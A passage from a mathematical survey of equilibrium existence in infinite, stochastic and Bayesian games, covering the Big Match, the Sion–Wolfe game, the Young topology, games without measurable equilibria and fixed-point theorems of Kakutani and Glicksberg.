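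The result also depends on how one averages over infinitely many stages. Neyman (2026), in *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges*, considers finitely additive weightings of the stages that don't change a set's weight when every stage in it moves one place later. Some of these agree with the ordinary long-run average whenever it exists, but others put all their weight on a set that makes up a vanishing share of all stages. Neyman constructs a weighting under which player 1 cannot guarantee more than 0 and player 2 cannot hold player 1's payoff below ½. In an ε-equilibrium player 1 would have to earn at least ½ − ε and at most ε, so none exists for ε below ¼.

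### Long-run averages with two, three and more agents

The Big Match is a finite *stochastic game*, meaning it has finitely many players, states and actions, and the actions affect which state comes next. Fink and Takahashi showed independently in 1964 that every such game with discounting has an exact equilibrium in which each player responds only to the current state. With long-run average payoffs, an exact equilibrium may not exist. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that approximate equilibria exist in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Vieille extended this to all two-player games in 2000. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) ranks Vieille's result among the foremost in the field. Mertens and Neyman's strategies can depend on the entire history, as the Big Match requires.

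For three or more players the question was still open in the second half of 2026, when Neyman called it "an open and challenging problem". Only special cases have been settled. Solan proved in *Three-Player Absorbing Games* that approximate equilibria exist for three players if the game has only one state that it can leave, as the Big Match does. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) adds a class of such games with more players, defined by an easily checked condition on which combinations of actions end the game. In 2002, Solan and Vieille proved a weaker version for every finite stochastic game by adding a mediator who sends the players private recommendations as they play.

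The open case matters for discounted agents too, because nobody knows another agent's discount factor exactly. Neyman asks whether a game has a robust equilibrium, meaning one choice of strategies that remains an approximate equilibrium, with nearly the same payoffs, when the agents' weights on the stages change a little. The distance between two lists of weights is the largest difference at any one stage. Very patient agents give every stage a tiny weight, so their lists are all close together, and those for discount factors 0.999 and 0.99999 are within 0.001 of each other. A robust equilibrium for patient agents must therefore use the same strategies for all sufficiently patient agents. Neyman proves that a finite stochastic game has robust equilibria exactly when it has equilibrium payoffs in the long-run sense, whose existence remains open for three or more players.

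Continuity is not necessary for approximate equilibria. *Existence of equilibria in repeated games with long-run payoffs* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2022) considers payoffs that depend only on what happens in the long run. Suppose the agents follow one fixed sequence of actions for n rounds and then switch to another. As n grows, these plans converge to the first sequence, but the agents always earn the payoff of the second. The payoff is therefore discontinuous unless it is the same for all sequences. The paper nevertheless proves that such a game, with finitely or countably many agents, has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε if each agent has finitely many actions. This result applies to repeated games, in which the same round recurs whatever the agents do. It does not cover the Big Match, where committing changes every later stage.

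### The Sion–Wolfe game

Payoffs can also jump when each agent acts only once. In Sion and Wolfe's game of two battlefields, player 1 sends a share x of its force to the first battlefield and the rest to the second, and player 2 does the same with a share y. Player 2 already has half a unit of force at the second battlefield. After a shift by a constant, player 1 receives from player 2

- −1 if y is strictly between x and x + ½,
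- 0 if y equals x or x + ½,
- 1 otherwise.

The payoff jumps along the lines y = x and y = x + ½. Sion and Wolfe showed that, if the players can randomise, the game's value depends on who must commit to a distribution first.

If player 1 commits first, it can guarantee at most 1/3, which it does by choosing 0, ½ and 1 with probability 1/3 each. Against y = ¼, for example, it loses 1 if it chose 0 and wins 1 if it chose ½ or 1. To see that it cannot guarantee more, let a be the probability that it chooses a number below ½. If a is at most 1/3, player 2 chooses y = 1. Player 1 then wins only with numbers below ½, so it earns at most a. If a is above 1/3, player 2 chooses a number just below ½. Player 1 then loses with almost all its numbers below ½ and wins with the rest, so it earns about 1 − 2a, which is less than 1/3.

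If player 2 commits first, it can hold player 1 to 3/7 but no lower. It does so by choosing ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To see why it can't do better, let a be the probability that player 2 chooses a number below ½, b the probability of a number from ½ up to but not including 1, and c the probability of 1, for any distribution it might use. Player 1 earns 1 − c by choosing 1, at least c − a by choosing 0, and nearly 1 − 2b by choosing a number just below ½. If all three payoffs were below 3/7, c would be above 4/7, a above 1/7 and b above 2/7, so the probabilities would sum to more than 1.

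In an ε-equilibrium, player 1 would have to earn at least 3/7 − ε and at most 1/3 + ε. Since 3/7 − 1/3 = 2/21, no ε-equilibrium exists for ε below 1/21.

Replacing the interval with a fine grid restores an equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, but the equilibrium payoffs depend on the grid. For grids that contain 0, ½ and 1, Khan and colleagues find that player 1 earns 0.4 if both players use the same grid, and 1/3 if player 2's grid has a point closer to ½ from below. If player 1's grid has the closer point instead, a similar calculation gives 3/7. A programmer who discretizes the interval before training two agents on this game would therefore affect the outcome by choosing the grid, however fine it is.

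### Jumps that do no harm

Other jumps in payoffs cause no difficulty. Suppose two software agents compete for a contract worth 1 by spending computing power. The agent that spends more wins the contract, a fair coin breaks ties, and both agents lose what they spend. At a tie, spending slightly more raises an agent's chance of winning from ½ to 1. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium. If the amounts differ, the winner could spend less and still win. If they are equal and below 1, either agent gains by spending slightly more. If they are equal and at least 1, either agent does better by spending nothing.

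But the contest does have an equilibrium in which each agent picks its spending uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Against such an opponent, spending s wins the contract with probability s, so the expected payoff is s − s = 0 for every s up to 1 and negative for larger s. Ties have probability zero, so the jump does not affect either agent's expected payoff. Together the agents spend 1 on average, which is the full value of the contract.

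Dasgupta and Maskin gave general conditions for such games in 1986. They replaced the interval by ever finer grids, took a Nash equilibrium on each, and used compactness to obtain a limit of these equilibria. The limit is an equilibrium if the payoffs converge to the payoffs there and no deviation becomes more profitable at the limit. To ensure this, they required that payoffs jump only on a thin set, such as a line in the square, and that the sum of all payoffs be upper semicontinuous. They also required that an agent at a jump be able to do about as well by moving its choice slightly to one side. In the contest, the payoffs sum to 1 minus total spending, which is continuous. An agent at a tie gains by spending slightly more, and the upper end of the range does not matter because no agent needs to spend more than 1. The Sion–Wolfe game meets the first two conditions but not the third. At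 x = y = 1 player 1 earns 0, but with any slightly smaller x it loses 1.

In 1999 Reny found a single condition, *better-reply security*, that allows a direct fixed-point argument. An agent can *secure* a payoff if some strategy earns it at least that much even when the others change their strategies slightly. A game is better-reply secure if, for every choice of strategies that is not an equilibrium and every limit of the agents' payoffs as strategies approach that choice, some agent can secure more than its own payoff in that limit.

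Suppose the agents in the contest tie at an amount s below 1. In any limit of nearby payoffs, at least one agent gets no more than ½ − s, and that agent can secure nearly 1 − s by spending slightly more. The game with two shops on a street fails the test. When both shops stand at 0.8, the payoffs for nearby positions can converge to 80% of the customers for the first shop and 20% for the second. The first shop can secure a share arbitrarily close to 80%, but no more. The second cannot secure more than 20%, because the first may stand just to its left.

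Khan and colleagues outline why a condition of this kind is enough. If the game had no equilibrium, every choice of strategies would have a neighbourhood throughout which a single reply improves some agent's payoff. By compactness, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the space, and one can blend their replies into a continuous map. Glicksberg's theorem gives this map a fixed point, where some agent would gain by switching to the strategy it already uses, which is impossible. Making this rigorous takes care because different neighbourhoods may involve different agents.

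These conditions are often easy to check, and many economic games meet them. But they exclude the games in which jumps in payoffs determine the result. Khan and colleagues object that the approach "succeeds by assumption where it should succeed by argument". The Big Match under long-run averages cannot be better-reply secure, since it has no exact equilibrium.

### Changing the rule for ties

Simon and Zame proposed in 1990 to treat the payoffs at a jump as undecided. At each jump they allow any weighted average of the limits of payoffs from nearby points. They prove that some selection from these payoffs, known as a *sharing rule*, gives the game an equilibrium in mixed strategies. On the street with two shops, the sharing rule gives the first shop 80% of the customers, instead of half, when both stand at 0.8, and this makes both shops standing at 0.8 an equilibrium.

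The altered game may differ greatly from the original. In the Sion–Wolfe game, the limiting payoffs at every tie include both a win and a loss for player 1, so a sharing rule may award all ties to either player. If player 1 wins ties, it can guarantee a payoff of 1 by choosing 1. If player 2 wins ties, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 picks ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the average payoff is 0. The original game's two values, 1/3 and 3/7, lie between these payoffs.

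A sharing rule can also lead an agent to choose badly. Khan and colleagues adapt an example by Stinchcombe in which an agent earns x for choosing a positive number x up to 1, and earns 2 for choosing 0. The payoffs converge to 0 as the positive numbers approach 0, so a sharing rule may replace the 2 with 0. The agent's best choice is then 1, which earns half of what choosing 0 earns in the original game. Two further objections concern randomness. The payoffs at a tie may depend on correlations between the agents' random choices, although agents randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium. These correlations may also differ between the equilibrium and a deviation from it, which makes comparing the two unfair. Khan and colleagues instead keep the original payoffs and enlarge the set of random choices.

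The tie-breaking rule is part of an auction or contest. If the platform that awards a contract breaks ties by tossing a coin, an equilibrium under another tie-breaking rule may not be an equilibrium for the agents there. For a large class of auctions, though, the choice of tie-breaking rule does not matter, as Jackson and Swinkels proved in a 2005 result cited by Khan and colleagues.

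## Continuous observations: where compactness and continuity pull apart

The proof that discounted payoffs are continuous relies on each agent having finitely many possible observations. This condition fails when an agent observes a real number, such as a price or a sensor reading. The agent's policies still form a compact set in the product topology, but some limits in that set have no expected payoff. The *Young topology*, which compares the average behaviour of policies, solves this problem for one agent and for several agents with independent signals. When several agents observe the same number, payoffs can be discontinuous even in the Young topology, and some games of this kind have no measurable equilibrium.

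### Limits without an expected payoff

Suppose an agent observes a random number x, uniform between 0 and 1, and then plays 0 or 1. Policy n plays the nth binary digit of x. No subsequence of these policies converges at every x, but some subnet does, and its limit is a function f whose value at each x is 0 or 1.

A function f of this kind is *measurable* if the event f(x) = 1 has a well-defined probability. No limit of the digit policies is measurable:

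1. The binary digits of x behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. Changing finitely many digits affects only finitely many of the policies, so f(x) stays the same.
2. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, an event that no finite number of independent tosses can influence has probability 0 or 1, if it has a probability. This applies to the event f(x) = 1.
3. Replacing x by 1 − x flips every digit and therefore flips f(x). (The exceptions are fractions such as ½ that have two binary expansions, and their total probability is zero.) Since 1 − x is uniform as well, f(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0 must be equally likely.
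4. The event would then have probability ½, which contradicts step 2. So it has no probability.

If the agent earns 1 for playing 1 and 0 for playing 0, every digit policy earns ½ on average, but f has no average payoff.

If we leave out the non-measurable functions, the set of policies is no longer compact, because the digit policies have no measurable limit. Payoffs can jump even when the limit is measurable. For example, the policies that play 1 only on a finite set of observations form a net that converges to "always play 1". Each of them earns 0, because x falls in a finite set with probability zero, but the limit earns 1.

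If a sequence of measurable policies converges at every x, the limit is measurable and the expected payoffs converge to the limit's payoff. But with uncountably many observations, Tychonoff's theorem guarantees only a convergent subnet, for which both conclusions can fail.

### The Young topology

In the Young topology, policies converge if the average probability of each action converges over every measurable set of observations. Two policies that differ only on a set of probability zero count as the same policy. The digit policies converge in this topology to the policy that plays 0 and 1 with probability ½ each, whatever x is. For example, among observations between 0 and 1/3, policy n plays 1 on a share ½ − 2⁻ⁿ of them, which is 0 for the first policy, ¼ for the second and about 0.499 for the tenth.

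The measurable policies form a compact set in this topology. With two actions, a version of the diagonal argument proves it:

1. For a policy π, let G(t) be the probability that x is at most t and the agent plays 1. Given any sequence of policies, the diagonal argument over the rational numbers t yields a subsequence along which G(t) converges for every rational t.
2. Between t and t + h, each G rises by at least 0 and at most h, because x falls in that interval with probability h. The limits have the same property, so they extend to a continuous function on the whole interval.
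3. A function with this property has a slope at almost every x, the slope lies between 0 and 1, and the function is the integral of its slope. That slope is the limit policy.
4. The average behaviour of the subsequence therefore converges on every interval. It also converges on every measurable set, because finite unions of intervals approximate any such set as closely as one likes.

In *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces*, Saldi (2023) uses the Banach–Alaoglu theorem to prove compactness for much more general observations. Subsequences are again enough, without nets. The set of actions must be compact. Without this condition, policy n could always play the number n, and the limit would assign probability zero to every bounded set of actions, so it would not be a policy. Probability escapes to infinity in the same way in the largest-integer game.

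A single agent's payoff is continuous in the Young topology. If the agent earns r(x, a) for playing a after observing x, its expected payoff is the integral of (1 − π(x))·r(x, 0) + π(x)·r(x, 1), where π(x) is the probability of playing 1. This is a weighted integral of π plus a constant, so it converges whenever the policies do, even if the reward is discontinuous in x.

### Two agents who see the same number

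Now let two agents observe the same x and earn 1 each if they play the same action. If both play the nth digit of x, they match with probability 1 for every n. As n grows, each agent's policy converges to a fair coin toss, and two independent tosses match with probability ½. The payoff therefore drops from 1 to ½ at the limit.

Assigning a different payoff at the limit would not remove the jump. If agent 2 plays the opposite of the nth digit, the agents never match, and if it plays the digit after the nth, they match half the time. Each agent's policies have the same limit in these cases as when both agents play the nth digit, but the payoffs are 0 and ½ instead of 1. The probability of matching is the average of π₁(x)π₂(x) + (1 − π₁(x))(1 − π₂(x)), which depends on the average of the product π₁(x)π₂(x), and the averages of two functions of x do not determine the average of their product.

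If agent 2 instead sees a number y independent of x, two agents who play the nth digits of their own numbers match with probability ½ for every n, which is also the probability in the limit. Payoffs are continuous whenever the signals are independent. If the reward for a given pair of actions has the form g(x)h(y), its contribution to the expected payoff is a product of two averages, one for each agent, and both averages converge as the policies converge. Finite sums of such products approximate any bounded measurable reward arbitrarily closely on average, so the whole payoff converges.

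The rewards need not vary continuously with the signals. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (Yüksel, 2018) uses this fact for teams, in which all agents share one payoff. If the agents' signals are independent and the payoff is continuous in their actions, then under mild compactness conditions the team has an optimal joint policy.

An agent's signal can also depend on what another agent does, and then a best joint policy may not exist. In an example of Yüksel's, agent A sees a sign s, which is +1 or −1, and chooses a number u. Agent B sees u + w, where w is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and guesses u. The team's loss is k(u − s)², for some positive k, plus the square of B's error.

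If A plays s, then half the time B sees 0 and cannot tell whether u is +1 or −1. Its best guess is 0, so the average cost is ½. If A plays s(1 + ε) instead, B sees one of the four numbers ±ε and ±(2 + ε) and can always work out u from it, so the cost is only kε². The team can therefore make the cost as close to zero as it likes, but never exactly zero, because that would require A to play exactly s. Yüksel points out that the example meets the usual requirements of compact sets and a continuous cost.

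Using the joint distribution of all signals and actions to avoid the jumps can fail, because in a limit of such distributions one agent's action may depend on a signal that only another agent has seen. Saldi (2017) explains this in *A topology for Team Policies and Existence of Optimal Team Policies*, and therefore puts a topology on each agent's policies separately.

### Milgrom and Weber's condition

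Most signals are neither identical nor independent. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, found a condition that is enough for an equilibrium to exist. Let p be the joint distribution of the agents' signals and any unobserved facts that affect payoffs. Let q be the distribution in which these variables are independent but each has the same distribution as in p. The condition, *absolute continuity of information*, requires every event with probability zero under q to have probability zero under p.

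Under this condition p has a density f relative to q. The expected payoffs are then the same as in a game with independent signals in which f multiplies every reward, so they are continuous in the Young topology. If the action sets are compact and the rewards are continuous in the actions, an equilibrium exists. Milgrom and Weber stated the result for joint distributions of an agent's signal and action. Balder's *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information* (1988) improved it and stated it for policies.

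The condition holds when there are countably many signals. It fails when two agents see the same uniformly distributed x, because the event that their signals are equal has probability 1 under p and 0 under q.

A little noise restores the condition. Suppose agent 2 sees x plus an error that is uniform between −0.01 and 0.01, and that numbers wrap around at the ends of the interval. The density f is 50 if the two signals are within 0.01 of each other, and 0 otherwise. If each agent plays the nth digit of its own signal, they match with probability 0.99 for n = 1, 0.84 for n = 5 and 0.51 for n = 10. The probability tends to ½ as n grows, so the payoff no longer jumps. With less noise, the probability gets close to ½ only at later digits.

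Milgrom and Weber assume that all agents derive their beliefs from one shared distribution, a *common prior*. *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) removes that assumption. It requires a single distribution ν, under which signals are independent, such that every agent, whatever its signal, assigns probability zero to any event that has probability zero under ν. In one example, two agents each receive a real number as a signal. After seeing t, agent i believes the other's signal is normally distributed with mean rt and variance σᵢ², where r is between 0 and 1. If the two variances differ, no common prior produces both beliefs, but the condition still holds.

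Kojevnikov and Song first find an equilibrium of a game in which the signals are independent with distribution ν. In that equilibrium, each agent plays a best reply except possibly after a set of signals with total probability zero. They then switch the agent to a best reply after those signals too. Every other agent assigns them probability zero, so the switch changes nobody else's payoff. The result is an equilibrium in which each agent plays a best reply after every signal.

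### Games with no measurable equilibrium

In 2003 Simon constructed a three-player game with finitely many actions per player that has equilibria but no measurable ones. In 2014 Hellman found a two-player game that lacks even approximate measurable equilibria. Kojevnikov and Song describe a version of it by Friedenberg and Meier that is simple enough to analyse directly.

Each agent receives an infinite string of binary digits, b₀b₁b₂…, as its signal and chooses L or M. It is certain that the other agent's signal is b₁b₂b₃…, the same string without its first digit. If b₀ is 0, the agent earns 3 if the two actions match and 2 if they differ. If b₀ is 1, it earns 4 if they match, 7 if it plays M against L, and 6 if it plays L against M. So an agent wants to match when its first digit is 0 and to differ when it is 1.

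Suppose the agents had measurable equilibrium policies, and consider strings whose digits are independent fair coin tosses.

1. After a 0, an agent is indifferent only if the other plays L with probability ½ at the shortened string. After a 1, it is indifferent only if that probability is 2/5. So an agent randomises only where the other also randomises at the shortened string, and it does so after at most one of the two possible first digits.
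2. The share of strings at which agent 1 randomises is therefore at most half of agent 2's share, and agent 2's is at most half of agent 1's. Both shares are zero.
3. At almost every string, then, an agent copies the other's action at the shortened string if the first digit is 0 and plays the opposite if it is 1. Repeating this n times shows that the action at b₀b₁b₂… is an action at bₙbₙ₊₁…, flipped once for each 1 among the first n digits.
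4. Since b₀ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever follows it, each agent plays L at exactly half of all strings. By step 3, it also plays L at exactly half of the strings that share any given first n digits.
5. But if a function is measurable and has two values, the first n digits predict its value with an error rate that shrinks to zero as n grows. In step 4 the error rate is always ½, which is a contradiction.

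The same argument, adjusted to allow small gains, also rules out measurable policies under which no agent can gain more than 0.05 at any string. Kojevnikov and Song's condition fails here because each string makes the agent certain of its opponent's string, and no single distribution can give positive probability to all of the uncountably many opposing strings that arise this way.

Non-measurable equilibria do exist. Each string is linked to only countably many others, so one can solve the game separately for each family of linked strings. As *Bayesian games with nested information* (2024) notes about Simon's game, the difficulty is combining these solutions into one measurable policy. An agent could not use a non-measurable policy, since any program that reads finitely many digits before it acts computes a measurable function.

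In *A Bayesian Game without epsilon equilibria*, Simon and Tomkowicz (2017) point out that the existence of approximate equilibria depends on the standard of approximation. Hellman's result applies when every agent must be close to its best reply after every signal. If agents need only be close on average, approximate equilibria exist, because agents can act badly after a few rare signals. Simon and Tomkowicz compare these signals to a firewall.

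In the game of strings, let both agents play L after any string that begins with twelve 1s. After any other string, an agent finds the first run of twelve 1s and works out the best replies backwards from there. One string in 4,096 starts with twelve 1s, and a bad action loses an agent at most 3, so the average loss is below 0.001.

Simon and Tomkowicz then construct a three-player game in which this does not work. Its random state assigns a fair coin toss to every node of an infinite branching tree. In an approximate equilibrium, one player's choice between its two actions must almost always follow from the parity of the first toss and its own choices at the two subtrees below. The number of dependencies doubles at each level, so a small set of signals can't break them all. The game has no measurable ε-equilibrium, even on average, for any ε up to 1/1000, which is a small bound because its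 payoffs run into the hundreds. It does have non-measurable equilibria.

### Discounted games with a continuum of states

In a stochastic game the agents usually all observe the current state. If the state is a real number, they share a continuous signal at every step, and Milgrom and Weber's condition fails. This matters for *stationary* policies, which respond only to the current state. A discounted game with finitely many states, actions and players always has an equilibrium in such policies.

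In 2013 Levy published two examples of discounted games with no stationary equilibrium. One contained an error, and Levy and McLennan supplied a new example in 2015. *On approximate and weak correlated equilibria in constrained discounted stochastic games* (2022) summarises the new example. The game has eight players with finitely many actions each, and the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. Whatever the players do, the distribution of the next state has a density relative to one fixed distribution, which puts half its weight evenly on the interval and half on the state 1.

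The usual method of proof explains the difficulty. Let v(x) be the agents' expected payoffs from state x onwards. Given v, the agents at each state face a finite one-shot game, where each receives the current reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state. This game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. For a stationary equilibrium, the one-shot equilibrium at x must also give the agents exactly v(x), so v has to be a fixed point.

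But a limit of equilibrium payoffs may not be an equilibrium payoff. Suppose that at each state x, two agents earn 3 each if both play A, 1 each if both play B, and nothing otherwise. Both play A or both play B, depending on the nth binary digit of x. Each agent's payoff is then 3 or 1 at each state, and its average over any set of states tends to 2 as n grows. The equilibria of this one-shot game pay only 3, 1 or ¾, so 2 is not an equilibrium payoff.

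Several theorems get around this problem:

- Mertens and Parthasarathy proved in 1987 that a broad class of these games has an equilibrium if policies may depend on the whole history. The agents can then expect different payoffs at the same state after different pasts, so no single function v has to reproduce itself.
- Nowak and Raghavan proved in 1992 that stationary policies are enough if the agents also see a new public random signal at each step. With a public coin toss, the agents in the example can switch between the two matching outcomes and earn 2 on average. The result is a correlated equilibrium, because the agents' actions depend on a shared random signal.
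- Duggan, in *Noisy Stochastic Games* (2012), obtained a stationary Nash equilibrium by adding noise to the transitions. Part of the next state has a continuous distribution that the current state and actions do not directly affect, and the agents can use it like a public coin. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2013) gives a more general condition. Roughly, the state must contain some continuous randomness that the transition probabilities ignore.

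Every policy is measurable when there are countably many states. Guo and Wen (2025), in *Nonstationary nonzero-sum Markov games under a probability criterion*, study players who each want their total reward to reach a target before the game enters a given set of states. A player's behaviour then depends on how much of the target is left, which could be any real number. Guo and Wen assume that all rewards and targets are rational, which keeps the number of histories countable. They prove that an equilibrium exists if each player has finitely many actions in each state and the game is certain to reach the given set.

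### The robust Markov game theorem of 2026

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) states an existence theorem for games whose state space may be infinite or continuous. In a *robust* Markov game, each agent maximises its payoff under the worst transition probabilities in some set around a nominal model. The theorem assumes finitely many agents, a fixed number of steps H, finitely many actions, and policies that respond only to the current state and the step number. It also assumes that each agent's rewards and nominal transitions are linear in known features of the state and that agent's own action, but the proof does not use this. The set of possible transitions is "fictitious", meaning that it surrounds the next-state distribution averaged over the other agents' actions.

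The proof treats one step at a time. It takes any function V from states to numbers between 0 and H as the payoff from the next step onwards. A policy for the current step maps each state to action probabilities, so the set of policies is a product with one copy of the agents' simplices for each state. This set is convex, and by Tychonoff's theorem it is compact in the product topology. Gai and Shi then apply Glicksberg's fixed-point theorem. They omit the check of its remaining conditions and the argument for moving from one step to the previous one, saying that both are similar to the proof for finitely many states.

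The proof does not require the policies or V to be measurable. This is enough when there are countably many states, but it leaves a gap when there is a continuum of them. Suppose that in the last step of a game, at every state, two agents each get a payoff of 3 if both play A and 1 if both play B. In one equilibrium of this step, both agents choose between A and B according to f, the non-measurable limit of the digit policies. Their payoff from this step is then a non-measurable function of the state, so at the previous step they have no expected payoff to maximise.

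The gap looks repairable. When V is fixed, an agent's payoff at a state depends only on what the agents do at that state, so the problem splits into a separate finite game for each state. Kakutani's theorem gives each game an equilibrium without any infinite product. If the rewards, the nominal transitions and the worst-case values are measurable, standard selection theorems allow a measurable choice of one equilibrium per state, and the resulting payoffs are also measurable. Working backwards from the last step then proves the result. This argument does not need payoffs to be continuous in the Young topology, because V is already fixed when the agents choose their actions.

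With an infinite horizon, there is no last step to work backward from. In *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023) study infinite-horizon games that are certain to reach a set of states with no further rewards, with one bound on the expected time that holds for all policies. Policies are measurable by definition, and the set of stationary policies is compact in the Young topology. They assume that rewards are bounded and continuous in the actions, and that transitions have densities relative to a fixed distribution and satisfy further continuity conditions. Under these assumptions, some stationary policies form an equilibrium even against deviations that depend on the whole history.

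The agents in these games observe the same state, so payoffs may not converge even when each agent's policy does, as with the digit policies. The continuity conditions have to ensure that payoffs converge. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's theorem covers discounted games as a special case, so it is compatible with Levy and McLennan's example only if those conditions exclude that example.

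## Convex best replies and the fixed-point step

The last two premises of the existence argument are that best replies form convex sets and that a fixed-point theorem applies to the best-reply map. Convexity holds for mixed strategies but often fails for policies, even for a single agent that acts twice. For agents with perfect recall, several proofs avoid this problem. Agents that forget may have no equilibrium in policies, even when everything is compact and continuous.

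### The theorems of Kakutani, Fan and Glicksberg

Kakutani's theorem of 1941 concerns a map φ that assigns to each point x of a set S a subset φ(x) of S. It has four hypotheses:

- S is a non-empty, compact and convex subset of a finite-dimensional space.
- φ(x) is never empty.
- φ(x) is always convex.
- φ has a *closed graph*: if xₙ converges to x, yₙ converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to φ(xₙ), then y belongs to φ(x).

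The conclusion is that some x belongs to φ(x).

To see why the last two hypotheses matter, let S be the interval from 0 to 1, and let φ(x) be {1} for x below ½ and {0} for x above ½. If φ(½) is {0, 1}, the graph is closed, but φ(½) is not convex and there is no fixed point. If φ(½) is {0}, every φ(x) is convex, but the graph is not closed and again there is no fixed point. If φ(½) is the whole interval, all the hypotheses hold and ½ is a fixed point.

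Fan and Glicksberg extended the theorem in 1952 to Hausdorff spaces that are *locally convex*, which means that every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex one. The product topology on policies qualifies, because a small neighbourhood limits the probabilities at finitely many histories to narrow ranges and leaves the rest free. Glicksberg derives the extension from Kakutani's theorem:

1. Fix a tolerance, in the form of a small convex neighbourhood V of zero. Since S is compact, some finite list of points comes within V of every point of S.
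2. Let T be the set of weighted averages of the listed points. It is compact, convex and finite-dimensional. For each x in T, let ψ(x) be the set of points of T that lie within V of φ(x). This set is non-empty by step 1 and convex because φ(x) and V are, and ψ has a closed graph.
3. By Kakutani's theorem, some x in T lies within V of φ(x).
4. Now shrink V. Since S is compact, a subnet of these points converges to some x*, and because φ has a closed graph, x* belongs to φ(x*).

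In endless matching pennies, if V restricts only the first six histories, T can be the six-dimensional cube of policies that play heads with probability ½ after every other history.

### Equilibrium in mixed strategies

Glicksberg then considers games with finitely many agents, in which each agent has a compact Hausdorff set of actions and payoffs are continuous in the actions. Every such game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies:

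1. Let mixed strategies converge when the average of every continuous function of the action converges. A mixed strategy then amounts to a list of averages, one per continuous function, and so to a point in a product of intervals. That product is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. The conditions that make a list of averages come from a probability distribution (for example, that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages) survive limits, so the set of mixed strategies is compact too. It is also convex.
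2. Expected payoffs are continuous for the same reason as with independent signals: agents randomise independently, and finite sums of products g(a)h(b) approximate any continuous payoff.
3. Best replies therefore exist. They form a convex set because an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own mixed strategy. If two strategies both earn the maximum m, then using one with probability λ and the other with probability 1 − λ earns λm + (1 − λ)m = m.
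4. The best-reply map has a closed graph. If each fₖ earns at least as much against gₖ as any alternative does, the same inequality holds between the limits.
5. The extended Kakutani theorem gives a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

The theorem also covers agents with infinitely many histories, if we treat each complete deterministic plan as a single action. With finitely many actions at each of countably many histories, the set of plans is compact because it is a product of finite sets, and discounted payoffs are continuous on it. So every discounted game with finitely many agents, actions and observations has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, whatever the agents remember.

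### Two best policies with a bad average

The linearity in step 3 does not carry over to policies. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, remembers its first choice, and earns 1 if the two choices agree. Its policy consists of three probabilities of choosing left: p at the start, q after left and r after right. Its expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is not linear in (p, q, r).

"Always left" is the policy (1, 1, 1) and "always right" is (0, 0, 0). Both earn 1, but their average, (½, ½, ½), earns only ½, so the set of best policies is not convex. It is a path along three edges of a cube, from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0). Kakutani's theorem therefore does not apply to the best-reply map on policies, even though the agent forgets nothing and acts only twice.

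Averaging two policies differs from tossing a coin to choose between them. An agent that tosses a coin once and then plays "always left" or "always right" earns 1. Under the average policy, the agent in effect tosses a new coin at each choice, and the tosses differ half the time.

### From mixed strategies back to policies

Kuhn's theorem turns a mixed strategy into a policy with the same consequences. For a history h, let R(h) be the probability that the agent's random plan prescribes every action the agent has taken in h. The policy plays action a at h with probability R(h, a)/R(h), where R(h, a) is the probability that the plan prescribes those actions and also a at h. If R(h) is zero, the policy can do anything at h. When these fractions are multiplied along a course of play, everything but the last numerator cancels, so each course of play is as likely as under the mixed strategy. For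 the agent that tosses one coin, the rule gives p = ½, q = 1 and r = 0, which is a best policy.

The rule works only if a history determines the agent's own past actions, since otherwise R(h) has no single value. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) defines perfect recall by this condition. An agent with perfect recall can also imitate any policy with a mixed strategy, by making all its random choices before play begins. So no policy gives it a higher payoff than its best mixed strategy, and the equilibrium from Glicksberg's theorem becomes an equilibrium in policies.

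Xie and colleagues reach the same conclusion for groups of language-model agents without a fixed-point theorem in infinite dimensions. They cut the game off after H steps. The shortened game has finitely many histories, so by Nash's and Kuhn's theorems it has an equilibrium in policies, which they extend arbitrarily to later histories. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can gain more than γᴴ/(1 − γ) in the endless game by deviating from these policies, because any net gain must come from rewards after step H. As H grows, a subsequence of the policies converges by compactness, and by continuity no agent can gain by deviating from the limit. With γ = 0.9, an equilibrium of the 66-step game is already a 0.01-equilibrium of the endless game.

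This proof is sound under its assumptions, which include perfect recall. Without that assumption, even the shortened game may have no equilibrium in policies.

### Optimal play at every history

In both proofs, agents may behave badly at histories that never arise in equilibrium. Requiring optimal play at every history rules out such behavior and also makes the set of best replies convex. In the game with two choices, optimal play after left requires q = 1 and optimal play after right requires r = 0, while p is free. The remaining policies form the middle edge of the path, from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which is convex.

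*Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* (Fink, 1964) uses this idea for discounted games with finitely many states that all agents observe. The policies depend only on the current state.

1. Fix a joint policy x. For each agent, let v(s) be the most it can earn from state s onwards if the others follow x. Then v(s) is the maximum, over the agent's action probabilities y at s, of its expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of v at the next state. Exactly one v satisfies this equation, because its right-hand side brings any two candidates for v closer by the factor γ.
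2. Let φ(x) be the set of joint policies under which every agent attains this maximum at every state. The quantity to be maximised is linear in y, so the best choices of y at one state form a convex set. The set φ(x) is a product of such sets and is convex as well.
3. Since v varies continuously with x, φ has a closed graph.
4. By Kakutani's theorem some x belongs to φ(x), and then no agent can gain by deviating, whatever the starting state.

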